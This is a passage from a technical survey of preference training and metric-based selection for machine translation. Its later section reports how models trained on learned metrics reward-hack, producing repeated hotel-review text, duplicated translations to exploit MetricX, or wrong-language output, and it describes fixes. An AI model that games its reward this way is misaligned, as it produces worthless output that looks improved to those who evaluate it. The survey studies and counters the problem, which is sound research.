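This is the loss of pairwise ranking optimisation, with β × log(P / P₀) in place of the weighted sum of features. At the start P equals P₀, so M is zero and the loss is 0.69. Each training step moves the parameters in the direction

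β × 1 / (1 + exp(M)) × (∇ log P(y₊) − ∇ log P(y₋))

The fraction is one half at first and shrinks as M grows, so pairs that the model already separates well have less influence. Rafailov and colleagues derived the loss from a KL-penalised objective, which includes the frozen copy and β.

In the example with candidates A, B and C, MBR decoding prefers B and ranks A last, although A is the model's most probable output. Finetuning on B alone pushes down both A and C, even though C is almost as good as B. Training on the pair, with B preferred and A rejected, gives B a weight of +1, A a weight of −1 and C a weight of 0, before the common factor, so it does not push C down.

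However, the loss depends only on how the ratio of the two probabilities changes. Suppose training raises B from 0.35 to 0.50 and lowers A from 0.40 to 0.25, which makes B twice as probable as A. If B instead fell to 0.175 and A to 0.0875, B would still be twice as probable as A, and the loss would be the same. But the preferred translation would have lost half its probability to other translations, possibly ones that nobody has scored.

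### Learning the ranking of MBR decoding

Yang and colleagues used DPO to train a model on the preferences of its own MBR decoding. They used BLOOMZ-mt, a multilingual language model with 7.1 billion parameters, and two related models. For each source sentence, the model generated 8, 16 or 32 random samples, and MBR decoding with BLEURT ranked them. They took the source sentences from old test sets and did not use the human references.

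These are the results for Chinese–English on the WMT 2021 test set. The DPO model learned from lists of only eight samples.

| BLOOMZ-mt | BLEURT | COMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 60.3 | 77.0 | 16.4 |
| MBR decoding, 8 samples | 61.6 | 77.6 | 13.5 |
| MBR decoding, 32 samples | 63.4 | 78.3 | 14.3 |
| Beam search after DPO | 63.9 | 78.7 | 18.0 |

After training, ordinary beam search did slightly better than MBR decoding with 32 samples, with a small fraction of the computation. BLEU also rose, whereas MBR decoding had lowered it. This may be because MBR decoding can only output one of the random samples, while beam search can still look for the trained model's most probable translation.

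The method did not help where MBR decoding barely improved on beam search. One of the three models had already been trained on human translations, and its French–English COMET score was 86.6 with beam search and 86.7 with MBR decoding over eight samples. DPO lowered the COMET score to 83.4, and BLEU fell from 44.2 to 27.3 because the outputs became too long.

Yang and colleagues did not finetune a model on the MBR winners alone, so their results show that preference pairs can transfer the gains of MBR decoding, but not how much the rejected translations contributed. They also report no human ratings.

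### How far the model may move

The constant β determines how far training has to move the model to reach a given margin. For M to reach 1, the odds of the preferred translation against the rejected one must grow by a factor of exp(1/β). This factor is about 4 when β is 0.7 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1, so a small β lets the model move a long way from where it started.

Yang and colleagues trained BLOOMZ-mt with five values of β and tested it on the same Chinese–English data:

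| β | BLEURT | COMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 60.3 | 77.0 | 16.4 |
| 0.1 | 64.5 | 71.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 64.8 | 73.5 | 11.8 |
| 0.5 | 64.0 | 76.1 | 14.3 |
| 0.7 | 63.3 | 77.7 | 16.4 |
| 0.9 | 61.8 | 77.9 | 17.6 |

With β at 0.1, BLEURT rose by more than four points while BLEU fell by 6.5 and COMET by 5.7. The researchers noticed that the outputs had become repetitive, which BLEURT penalised much less than the other two metrics. They had also used BLEURT to rank the training pairs. Anyone who chose β by BLEURT would have picked 0.3, which lowered both BLEU and COMET, while only 0.9 improved all three metrics.

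### Which candidates to pair

A ranked list of 32 candidates contains 496 possible pairs. Yang and colleagues tried four ways of choosing among them:

- the best candidate with the worst
- the best with the middle one, and the middle one with the worst
- every candidate with the next one in the ranking
- candidates a fixed number of places apart, such as the first with the third and the third with the fifth

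| Pairs | BLEURT, 8 samples | BLEURT, 16 samples | BLEURT, 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst | 63.3 | 63.9 | 63.9 |
| Best, middle and worst | 63.9 | 64.2 | 63.6 |
| All neighbours | 62.5 | 62.4 | 60.4 |
| Fixed distance | 62.3 | 63.5 | 62.9 |

Using all neighbouring pairs worked worst with longer lists. With 32 samples, it produced 31 pairs per sentence and almost no improvement. Neighbours in such a list often have nearly equal BLEURT scores, and the difference may only be noise, but DPO treats every pair as a clear preference.

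Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, used the same translation model. They trained one version on the best and worst of 32 samples, and another on those pairs plus an equal number of near-ties, each made of the two samples with the closest BLEURT scores. Adding the near-ties made translation worse and kept the model closer to its starting point.

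The theory of DPO suggests why. If judges would prefer y₊ with probability p, the ideal model multiplies the starting odds of y₊ against y₋ by

(p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

With β at 0.7, this factor is about 23 when p is 0.9 and 1 when p is 0.5. A true tie therefore trains the model to keep the odds unchanged. Chen and colleagues also changed the loss to allow pairs to be labeled as ties, and the extra pairs then no longer lowered translation quality.

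The widest gap in score between preferred and rejected translations isn't necessarily the best either. In *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024) built nine sets of pairs from one model's samples, varying the average scores of the preferred and rejected translations. Training worked best when the preferred translations scored about 5% above the model's ordinary output and the rejected ones about 10% below it, while very bad rejected translations helped less.

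The other candidates can still be useful. *M²PO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) pairs the best of eight candidates with the worst, the second best with the second worst, and so on, and gives more weight to pairs with a larger gap. The order of the pairs in training may also matter. *CLewR* (Dragomir, Brad and Ionescu, 2026) reports consistent gains for three model families from going through the pairs several times, each time from easy to hard.

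### Contrastive preference optimisation

DPO has to run two models, the one in training and the frozen copy. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, drop the frozen copy and add the ordinary finetuning loss on the preferred translation. The loss of contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) is

log(1 + exp(−β × [log P(y₊) − log P(y₋)])) − log P(y₊)

Without the frozen copy, training needs about half the memory and computation. The second term penalizes lowering the probability of the preferred translation, which DPO does not. Xu and colleagues prove that, apart from a constant, the first term is an upper bound on a DPO loss if the frozen model gives every preferred translation a probability of 1. No real starting model comes close to that, so the support for CPO comes from its results rather than from this proof.

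Training started from ALMA, a translation model with 13 billion parameters, and used about 2,000 sentences in each of ten language directions. Each sentence had three translations: a human reference, one by GPT-4 and one by ALMA. The largest versions of CometKiwi and XCOMET scored all three without using the reference as a standard. The highest-scoring translation became the preferred one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one, so the human reference could be rejected.

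For translation into English, CometKiwi rated ALMA's output above the reference for 73% of the sentences, and XCOMET did so for 60%. Xu and colleagues conclude that human references can be poor training targets. One of their examples is a sentence about Haiti's electoral council, the CEP. The reference reads "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years", and they fault it for not spelling out the abbreviation. But the data come from FLORES-200, whose developers started from English texts, so this reference is the original sentence. Michel Martelly was Haiti's president, and the council was the fifth of his presidency. The translator into Chinese wrongly wrote that he had joined the council for the fifth time, and both ALMA and GPT-4 translated that mistake. A metric that compares the output with the Chinese cannot detect it. Some of the English references may therefore have scored lower because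 of errors in the source sentences.

The table gives average scores on the WMT 2021 and 2022 test sets.

| Further training of ALMA | CometKiwi, from English | XCOMET, from English | BLEU, from English | CometKiwi, into English | XCOMET, into English | BLEU, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.66 | 92.76 | 31.87 | 81.50 | 86.74 | 35.82 |
| Finetuning on the preferred translation | 82.42 | 92.54 | 30.90 | 81.99 | 88.40 | 36.53 |
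| DPO | 82.07 | 92.25 | 30.87 | 81.36 | 86.58 | 35.28 |
| DPO plus finetuning loss | 84.74 | 93.53 | – | 82.42 | 89.05 | – |
| CPO | 85.74 | 94.05 | 27.03 | 82.43 | 89.11 | 35.45 |

Neither finetuning on the preferred translations alone nor plain DPO improved ALMA's translations from English, but combining the two raised its CometKiwi score by three points and took it past GPT-4 (83.83). For translation into English, finetuning on the preferred translations alone achieved 70% of CPO's gain on XCOMET. Adding the finetuning loss to DPO helped almost as much as CPO, so dropping DPO's frozen copy of the model mainly saves computation.

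Xu and colleagues used the same metrics to choose the pairs and score the results, and BLEU for translations from English fell by almost five points. They therefore had four bilingual speakers rate translations of 400 Chinese–English sentences from 0 to 6. The average rose from 4.86 for ALMA to 5.16 for the CPO model. The raters preferred the CPO model's translation for 37.5% of the sentences and ALMA's for 22.2%. This is good evidence that CPO improved translation in that direction, but the raters did not see translations from the model finetuned on the preferred translations alone, and nobody rated translations from English, where BLEU fell most.

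The rejected translation has to be plausible. When Xu and colleagues replaced it with a copy of the preferred translation in which words had been randomly deleted and swapped, the CometKiwi score for translations from English was 83.13 instead of 85.74. The garbled candidate in the hope-and-fear example was a poor choice for the same reason.

### Checking the metric against human judges

Xu and colleagues chose their metrics because these had correlated well with human ratings elsewhere. In *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics*, Agrawal, de Souza and colleagues (2024) first tested whether metrics could identify the better of several good translations. Five strong systems translated 200 English–German and 200 Chinese–English sentences, and one linguist for each language pair scored all the translations from 0 to 100.

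The best metric averaged two sizes of XCOMET. Its top choice was also a top choice of the linguist for 47.0% of the English–German sentences and 48.7% of the Chinese–English ones. Because the linguists often gave several translations the top score, a random choice would have succeeded about 26% and 39% of the time, respectively. The metric was therefore informative but far from reliable, especially for Chinese–English.

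Agrawal and colleagues then used this metric to build MT-Pref, a collection of 18,000 preference pairs in 18 language directions. Up to six systems translated each new source sentence, and the translations with the highest and lowest metric scores formed a pair. People had checked the metric but did not check these pairs.

They trained TowerInstruct, a translation model with 7 billion parameters, on MT-Pref in several ways. The scores are for translation from English. MetricX is an error score here, so lower is better. The last column shows how often the model gave the linguists' favourite translation a higher probability than their least favourite.

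| Training on MT-Pref | chrF | COMET | MetricX | Agreement with linguists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.25 | 84.32 | 1.78 | 53.25% |
| Finetuning on the preferred translation | 53.29 | 84.26 | 1.92 | 58.50% |
| DPO | 49.90 | 84.64 | 1.44 | 59.50% |
| DPO plus finetuning loss | 52.42 | 84.99 | 1.58 | 58.25% |
| CPO | 52.95 | 85.05 | 1.59 | 59.50% |

Plain DPO lowered the probability of both the preferred and the rejected translations during training, which its loss allows. It had the best MetricX score and the worst chrF score. CPO improved on the original model by every measure. Finetuning on the preferred translations alone achieved most of the gain in agreement with the linguists but didn't improve COMET or MetricX. With only about 400 sentences, differences of a point or so in the last column could easily be due to chance.

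The source of the preferred translations also matters. Agrawal and colleagues trained the same model with CPO twice, once on 6,000 of Xu and colleagues' pairs and once on 6,000 from their own dataset, MT-Pref. The COMET scores were almost equal (84.76 and 84.81), but chrF was 51.02 with the older pairs and 52.98 with MT-Pref. The older pairs also made the outputs longer. GPT-4 had written about 45% of the preferred translations in that collection, and they were longer on average than the rejected ones, so the model may have learned GPT-4's habits along with its better translations.

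### The winner alone or the pair

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues ran the most direct test of what the rejected translation adds. They trained ALMA on the same preferred translations with CPO and with ordinary finetuning, and varied where the candidates came from. XCOMET ranked the candidates. These are the scores for translation from English:

| Source of the candidates | XCOMET, winner only | XCOMET, CPO | CometKiwi, winner only | CometKiwi, CPO | chrF, winner only | chrF, CPO |
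|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA, GPT-4 and reference | 92.38 | 92.75 | 81.67 | 83.60 | 50.28 | 47.69 |
| ALMA and GPT-4 | 92.22 | 92.44 | 81.33 | 81.97 | 50.05 | 50.67 |
| ALMA only, 50 samples | 92.17 | 92.69 | 81.54 | 82.91 | 49.41 | 49.02 |
| Reference always preferred | 92.35 | 86.97 | 81.94 | 80.01 | 50.12 | 39.81 |
| GPT-4 always preferred | 91.96 | 90.50 | 80.83 | 78.81 | 50.73 | 50.22 |

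Before this training, ALMA scored 91.91 on XCOMET, 81.17 on CometKiwi and 49.49 on chrF.

In the first three rows, the preferred translation could come from any source, and CPO beat finetuning on both neural metrics. The third row is the clearest case because both translations in each pair came from the same model. There, adding the rejected translations tripled the XCOMET gain from 0.26 to 0.78, with slightly lower chrF. For translation into English, it roughly doubled the gain, from 0.71 to 1.55.

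CPO did much worse than finetuning when the preferred translation always came from the same outside source. When that source was the human reference, CPO lowered ALMA's scores on all three metrics, including the one used to build the pairs. This is probably because the model could distinguish preferred translations from rejected ones by their style, so the loss pushed it away from its own style whether or not its translation was wrong. Finetuning doesn't train against rejected translations, and with it the scores stayed close to the original or improved.

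This may also explain some disappointing results in other work. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation* (2025) reports that CPO consistently did worse than instruction tuning with contrasting examples for Lebanese Arabic, and suggests that this may be partly because the rejected translations came directly from the model. *X-ALMA* (2024) describes "over-rejection" as a general problem of preference training for translation and adapts the strength of the rejection to reduce it.

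Later comparisons mostly agree that also training against rejected translations helps. Wang, Xu and colleagues compared finetuning on only the highest-ranked candidates with CPO, which also uses rejected ones. For a 9-billion-parameter model, finetuning raised the average XCOMET score from 87.16 to 87.79, and CPO raised it to 88.59. For a 4-billion-parameter model, finetuning raised the score from 85.16 to 86.20, and CPO raised it to 86.57, so finetuning achieved about three quarters of CPO's gain.

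In *Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared training on ranked pairs of a model's own translations with training on more human translations. They took three models already trained on human translations and continued training them on new sentences. Training on human translations of these sentences raised COMET by 0.04 to 0.06 points. Training on pairs of the models' own translations of the same sentences, ranked with the help of the human ones, raised it by 0.66 to 1.15 points. Some pairs compared translations made with and without the surrounding text. The size of the difference is uncertain because COMET was used both to rank the pairs and to score the results, but it suggests that a model can still learn from its own mistakes when more human examples add little.

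Most of the evidence that training against rejected translations helps comes from XCOMET and closely related metrics, which were also used to select the preference pairs. The MetricX scores reported by Agrawal and colleagues are a partial exception. Readers would probably notice the advantage of CPO over finetuning on the preferred translation alone, but this is not established, because neither Agrawal and colleagues nor Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues had people rate the trained models.

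### Pairs from human corrections

Translation companies can also get pairs from their translators' corrections of machine output. The corrected version, called a post-edit, is the preferred translation and the original output is the rejected one, so no metric is needed to rank them.

*Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits* (Berger, Eschbach-Dymanus et al., 2025) used such pairs to teach a model the German terms preferred at the software company SAP. SAP's dictionary lists 27 translations of "transfer" alone. After finetuning on about 124,000 post-edits, the model chose the right term 53.7% of the time. Further finetuning on only the words that make up the terms raised this to 56.1%, and combining that with training against the rejected translations raised it to 56.3%. Training against the rejected translations therefore added almost nothing to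 accuracy, although the combination preserved general translation quality better (83.03 COMET versus 82.74).

The opposite happened when the post-edits were out of date. In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) wanted to improve a 120-billion-parameter model at Amazon, but their post-edits corrected the output of older, weaker systems. The corrections were better than the new model's translations in style and fluency but worse in most other ways. For English–Hindi, a language model checked each translation for seven kinds of error. Finetuning on the post-edits raised the share that passed all seven checks by only 1.8 percentage points, and DPO lowered it by 0.4.

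Dhaipule and colleagues changed the loss so that it tends to lower the probability of both translations, but lowers the rejected one more. They also added one penalty for making the model's original translation less probable and another for changing the model's distribution at each token. With all three changes, the pass rate rose by 14.9 points. Professional translators checked 2,000 segments and found a similar rise of 13.8 points. By contrast, BLEU against the post-edits rose by 8.4 points with finetuning and fell by one point with the new method.

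The three changes only worked together. Without the token-level penalty the gain was 7.4 points, and with the downward push alone it was 0.6. The new method also lowered the share of translations that passed the accuracy check, by 5.4 points in the language model's assessment and by 3.5 in the translators'. Dhaipule and colleagues recommend it only for outdated corrections. If the preferred translation is better than what the model already produces, they consider methods that imitate that translation more suitable.

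## What goes wrong when the selecting metric becomes the training target?

When Yang and colleagues let DPO move a model far from its starting point, its score rose on BLEURT, the metric that had ranked their training pairs, but fell on COMET. Such a result can come from reward hacking, which combines three failures. First, the metric gives some bad translations high scores. Selection then picks those translations, even if the system would rarely have output them otherwise. Finally, if researchers evaluate with the same metric, or one with the same weakness, the damage looks like an improvement.

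### Wrong numbers and names

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used MBR decoding to find errors that a metric barely penalises. They trained one German-to-English model and one English-to-German model, drew 100 random samples for each of about 1,000 news sentences per direction, and used different utilities to choose among them. One sentence is about a musician leaving a band in 1970, but the translation chosen with COMET has 1980. COMET made errors like this even though most of the samples in such cases contained the right number and COMET also takes the source sentence as an input.

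A program counted such errors by comparing the numbers in each translation with those in the source, and people's names with those in a human translation. A match score of 100 in the table means that everything agreed. Some mismatches are harmless, such as "15:00" for "3 pm", so the researchers also checked the numbers by hand. The percentages show the genuine errors they found, with both directions combined.

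| Output | Numbers, German–English | Numbers, English–German | Genuine number errors | Names, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 95.9 | 95.7 | – | 70.0 |
| MBR with BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 | 4.4% | 62.5 |
| MBR with chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 4.6% | 62.4 |
| MBR with COMET (2020) | 90.3 | 89.1 | 7.2% | 54.2 |
| MBR with COMET (2021) | 82.4 | 77.1 | 16.6% | 53.3 |
| Second human translation | 94.8 | 95.7 | – | 77.7 |

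The 2020 version of COMET was trained on direct assessments and the 2021 version on MQM ratings, which are more careful human judgments, but the weakness remained.

Amrhein and Sennrich then changed one detail in a human translation and measured how much its average COMET score against the 100 samples fell. The score fell by an average of 0.037 for a changed number, 0.068 for a changed name, and 0.232 for a changed ordinary noun. Two human translations of the same sentence differed by about 0.11, so a slightly better choice of words can easily outweigh a wrong number. This may be why an earlier test at WMT missed the problem. In that test, COMET usually scored a correct translation above one with swapped numbers, but real candidates differ in many ways at once.

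Poor pseudo-references were only part of the cause. Even with human translations as references, changing a number lowered the score by only 0.068, compared with 0.360 for changing a noun. Retraining COMET on about 61,000 extra examples with altered numbers and names, which were given lower scores, helped somewhat. The number match rose from 90.3 to 92.7 for German–English and from 89.1 to 90.2 for English–German, closing less than half the gap to beam search.

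### What selection adds

COMET's weakness in detecting wrong numbers does little harm when it scores beam search output, because beam search rarely gets numbers wrong. It matters more when COMET chooses among 100 samples, some of which are likely to contain such errors.

Suppose that a candidate's score is its true quality plus the metric's error, and that the two are independent and normally distributed with the same variance. A candidate that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better in quality, and the other point is metric error. A second metric whose errors have the same variance and a correlation of 0.5 with those of the first would show an average gain of 1.5 points, which also overstates the improvement.

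In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) measured the true gain with human raters. They drew 128 candidates per sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro, a general language model, and chose among them by MBR decoding or QE reranking, using many metrics. The raters used MQM to score 400 sentences in each of six language pairs. Choosing with a single metric was generally no better than greedy decoding. In four cases it was significantly worse, including MBR decoding with MetricX for Chinese–English and reranking with MetricX-QE for English–Malayalam.

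Earlier human evaluations, such as those in Freitag and colleagues' experiments with BLEURT, favoured MBR decoding with a single metric. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that those gains came mainly from better fluency and style, which modern language models already have. Some of their ratings fit this explanation. For Chinese–English user reviews, MBR decoding with MetricX improved the fluency part of the MQM score from 0.51 to 0.22 but worsened the accuracy part from 1.23 to 2.36 (lower is better).

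In one example from Kovacs and colleagues, a seller says an order has not been shipped yet and can go out in the afternoon. MBR decoding with MetricX chose a fluent translation in which the item is out of stock. They think such choices may happen partly because MetricX compares a candidate only with the pseudo-references, not with the source. But XCOMET, which does use the source, led to the same choice.

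### Evaluating with another metric

The usual precaution is to select with one metric and evaluate with another. These are the automatic scores from the same experiment, averaged over 14 language pairs. Lower is better for MetricX, and higher is better for the others.

| Selection | MetricX | XCOMET | CometKiwi | COMET | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | 1.58 | 82.3 | 76.8 | 85.2 | 57.2 |
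| MBR with MetricX | **0.66** | 85.5 | 79.0 | 84.9 | 50.3 |
| Reranking with MetricX-QE | 0.90 | 84.4 | 78.3 | 84.4 | 49.3 |
| MBR with XCOMET | 1.25 | **89.9** | 80.8 | 85.0 | 50.4 |
| Reranking with CometKiwi | 1.43 | 86.6 | **85.5** | 85.2 | 51.7 |

Selecting translations with a metric improves that metric most, much as each loss improved its own measure in Kumar and Byrne's experiment. But selecting with MetricX-QE also raises XCOMET and CometKiwi scores, even though the human raters found the selected translations worse than the greedy ones. Evaluating with XCOMET, a different metric from the one used for selection, would still have shown a significant improvement.

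Pombal and colleagues, who call the problem metric interference, examined it sentence by sentence. They tried two ways of improving the greedy English–Chinese translations of a model with 7 billion parameters. When they switched to a model with 70 billion parameters, which involves no metric, COMET and chrF changed in the same direction for over 70% of the sentences. When they applied MBR decoding with COMET to the small model, COMET rose from 87.22 to 88.38 but chrF fell from 43.23 to 39.75. About a third of the sentences had a higher COMET score and a lower chrF score. Sentences with no change in chrF gained almost 2 COMET points, a difference at which people would normally prefer the higher-scoring system about 95% of the time. MBR decoding with BLEURT also inflated COMET, but by less.

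Good paraphrases could also explain the gap between COMET and chrF, but Pombal and colleagues found the same distortion when they compared COMET with human scores from WMT 2024. One system there that used COMET for MBR decoding ranked first in all 11 language pairs on the automatic metrics, but not in the human evaluation.

Interference was milder when a metric was only used to filter the training data. Pombal and colleagues trained a small language model on 80,000 sentence pairs selected from 10 million with a QE metric. The model again scored best on the metric used to select its data. But filtering with CometKiwi also raised chrF, from 24.36 with random data to 26.57, and scores on most of the other metrics improved too.

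They also propose a correction, MintAdjust, which learns to predict a translation's COMET score from its scores on other metrics. It learns this from the output of a system that did not use COMET to choose its translations. The predicted score then replaces the real one for the system that did use COMET. On the WMT 2024 data, the correction hardly changed how well COMET matched human rankings of whole systems. Agreement, where 1 is perfect, went from 0.8277 to 0.8278 over all systems and from 0.6775 to 0.6846 among the strongest. XCOMET and MetricX, which had not selected any of the translations, did no better than COMET (0.8199 and 0.8219 over all systems).

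A version of MintAdjust that used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other systems reached 0.8656. That figure is probably too high, because this version was the best of many tried on the same test data. Simply rescaling the same metrics and averaging them sentence by sentence gave 0.8457, which suggests that much of the improvement came from combining several metrics with human references.

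Human evaluation avoids the metrics' errors but takes far more work. Kovacs and colleagues needed ratings for nearly 30,000 translations to compare 11 to 15 systems in six language pairs, and could afford only one rater for each translation.

### Training towards the fault

A metric's weakness can do much more damage when the metric guides training. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, trained ordinary translation models by maximum likelihood and then applied minimum risk training with six metrics in turn. The metrics scored 12 candidates per sentence against human references, except BARTScore, which used the source for some languages.

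For English–German, training with BLEURT raised the BLEURT score by 15% and lowered BLEU to zero. The model's most frequent output was a German text praising a hotel's location and helpful staff. It appeared for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, and a nearly identical text appeared for another 386. BLEURT scores this text 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you", on a scale where a perfect translation scores about 1. Yan and colleagues call such outputs universal translations.

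The training data may be part of the explanation, because it contained many hotel reviews and the model could easily produce similar sentences. Training with BARTScore, which uses a language model to measure how probable one text is given another, made the model repeat "Mallorca!" over and over. Other metrics were safer. Training on COMET for English–German raised COMET by 13% and lowered BLEU by 15%, but the model still produced translations.

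BLEURT also caused no collapse when the target language was English. This agrees with *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021), which used BLEURT as the reward for translation from German, Romanian, Russian and Japanese into English. Crowd workers who compared the translations with references tended to rate the BLEURT-trained models above the original ones for adequacy and covering the whole meaning, even though BLEU had fallen. Only the advantage in coverage was consistent across languages.

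QE metrics can fail in the same way. *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used RAFT to train repeatedly on the best of eight candidates, as scored by an early QE version of COMET. The metric had obvious faults. For a Chinese heading about how to drink Red Label whisky, it gave a correct English translation 2.84, but a German translation 4.58 and an English one with five invented rules for responsible drinking 5.60.

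Across four translation directions between English, Ukrainian and Czech, NLLB-200's average BLEURT score fell from 59.4 to 41.4 because many outputs were in the wrong language, while COMET rose from 71.2 to 73.6. For Czech–Ukrainian, BLEURT fell from 43.4 to 30.1 while COMET rose from 57.3 to 73.8. Both metrics used human references, so a reference-based metric can also rise when translation quality collapses.

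He and colleagues observed that these errors were rare at first and then increased suddenly late in training. A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a faulty translation has a probability of one in a million and always gets the highest score. Choosing once from 128 candidates would output it about 0.013% of the time. If the model instead chooses from only eight candidates, learns the resulting distribution perfectly and repeats the process, the faulty translation would make up 3% of the selected outputs after five rounds, 23% after six and 88% after seven. Real training is less exact, but it can also spread a fault faster because the model uses the same parameters for every sentence.

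Selecting with BLEURT and training on it can give very different results. For English–German, Freitag and colleagues improved translation by using BLEURT to select among candidates, while Yan and colleagues trained a model on it and the model produced hotel reviews. The two experiments used different models and versions of BLEURT, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, MBR decoding can only choose from the sampled candidates, and the candidates for a sentence about politics will rarely include a hotel review.

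### Closing known holes

Many of the faulty outputs were in the wrong language or were far too long or short, so He and colleagues excluded any candidate with either fault. In the experiment where training had collapsed, this raised BLEURT to 65.9, above the starting score of 59.4. The rule made little difference where training had not collapsed, and it cannot catch a fluent hallucination of normal length.

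In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) found further faults when they trained language models with GRPO, using the QE form of MetricX-24 as the reward. One small model learned to write its translation twice. MetricX-24 can score a translation with or without a reference, and it apparently treated the second copy as a perfectly matching reference. Other outputs paraphrased the source without translating it, added or omitted content, or were in the wrong language.

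Their method, WALAR, adds two checks to the reward. The first identifies the output's language and gives the lowest possible reward, −25, if it is the wrong one. The second matches words in the source with words of similar meaning in the translation. It computes the share of words on each side that have a match and combines the two shares into one score, F1, between 0 and 1. Invented material lowers the share in the translation, and omissions lower the share in the source. For an output in the right language, the reward is

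MetricX score + 20 × F1

where the MetricX score lies between −25 and 0. Copying source words would produce perfect matches, so the program first masks any passages in another language.

The table shows results for LLaMAX3, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters. The last two columns are averages for translation from seven languages into many others. Any output in the wrong language gets the worst possible XCOMET score.

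| Training reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.67% | 83.0 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| MetricX only | 92.43% | 40.0 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79.1 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| MetricX, language and word checks | 4.44% | 65.2 | 18.11 | 70.25 |
| Human reference | 0% | 62.0 | – | – |

Training included a small penalty for moving away from the starting model, but this did not prevent the collapse. The language check fixed the most visible fault and raised XCOMET, but spBLEU fell below its starting value because the translations contained too much. Only the word check corrected this excess, though it would have looked slightly harmful if judged by XCOMET alone. The word check also depends on its weight, as raising the factor from 20 to 25 lowered spBLEU from 19.71 to 16.66 on development data.

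Human annotators compared translations from before and after WALAR training. They preferred the new version for 42% of the Azerbaijani–Portuguese sentences and the old one for 24%. For English–Kannada, the figures were 51% and 10%.

Liu and colleagues also used the complete reward for selection alone. They drew 32 candidates per sentence, kept the best and finetuned LLaMAX3 on it once. Averaged over all 1,414 language directions, the results were:

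| Method | spBLEU | XCOMET | MetricX (closer to zero is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMAX3 | 17.27 | 64.97 | −7.42 |
| Finetuned on the best of 32 | 18.82 | 67.27 | −6.70 |
| GRPO | 19.49 | 71.34 | −5.40 |

Finetuning once on selected translations achieved 70% of GRPO's gain on spBLEU, but only 36% on XCOMET and MetricX. GRPO was better on every measure, so continued training with a repaired reward helped more than selecting once. But GRPO's advantage was largest on the metric in the reward and on another neural metric, so some of it may come from inflated scores rather than better translation.

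### Updating the reward

Another approach is to keep changing the reward as the translator changes. In *RIVAL*, a study of Chinese–English video subtitles, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) first trained a reward model to tell GPT-4o's translations from those of a weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B. The reward model was 99.5% accurate, but when they trained Qwen with it, Qwen began to translate lines that were not in the source. The reward kept rising, while the quality of the translations, as judged by GPT-4o, first improved and then got worse.

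The reward model had only learned to recognise the mistakes Qwen made before training. RIVAL therefore alternates between training the two models. After each round of GRPO, the reward model learns to distinguish GPT-4o's translations from Qwen's latest translations and some of its older ones.

GPT-4o's average rating was 3.13 for the original Qwen and 3.46 after supervised finetuning on GPT-4o's translations. With RIVAL, it was 3.26 after the first round, 3.68 after the second and 3.53 after the third. Updating the reward helped once, but the rating then fell even though CometKiwi rose slightly, from 66.27 to 66.49. The ratings are also not independent of the training, because GPT-4o wrote the translations that the reward model treated as good.

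On news translation, Li and colleagues also trained the reward model to predict BLEU. English–Chinese BLEU then rose from 34.76 after the first round to 39.39 after the third, whereas it fell from 33.34 to 30.14 without the BLEU training. CometKiwi after the third round was also slightly higher with the BLEU training (72.60 against 71.91).

### Combining metrics

Combining metrics helped the tuned reranker of Fernandes and colleagues, probably because different metrics make different mistakes. In the simple model above, selecting by the average of two metrics increases the true gain by about 15% if their errors are independent, but only by about 7% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

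Kovacs and colleagues ranked the 128 candidates by each of several metrics and chose the candidate with the best average rank. Their most successful combination included both neural and word-overlap metrics. In human ratings, it was significantly better than greedy decoding overall and was the best system in five of the six language pairs. In the example with the seller, COMET and CometKiwi gave the mistranslation low scores, and the combination avoided it. The human ratings are the strongest evidence for any of the remedies, because they cover languages as different as German, Hausa and Malayalam.

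Combining metrics also prevented the collapse in training. Yan and colleagues used entropy to measure how varied the outputs were. With BLEURT alone, it was 6.58 bits, equivalent to choosing among about 96 equally likely sentences. Adding either BERTScore or COMET to the reward raised it to 11.55 bits, the maximum for 3,003 outputs. High entropy shows only that the model no longer repeated itself, but COMET also rose and the word-overlap scores stayed roughly stable. Adding the ordinary maximum likelihood loss also prevented the collapse when it made up about half of the objective.

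Soetedjo and colleagues try to remove the errors from a single metric instead. They treat the table of utilities in MBR decoding as a mixture of signal and noise, and use singular value decomposition to keep only its one to three strongest patterns. With BLEURT as the utility and one pattern kept, BLEURT fell by 1.0 points while BLEU rose by 0.56 and CometKiwi by 0.16. With BLEU as the utility, every score fell. The method can remove errors that affect only a few comparisons, but a weakness like COMET's trouble with numbers affects comparisons with every pseudo-reference, so it would probably remain among the strongest patterns.

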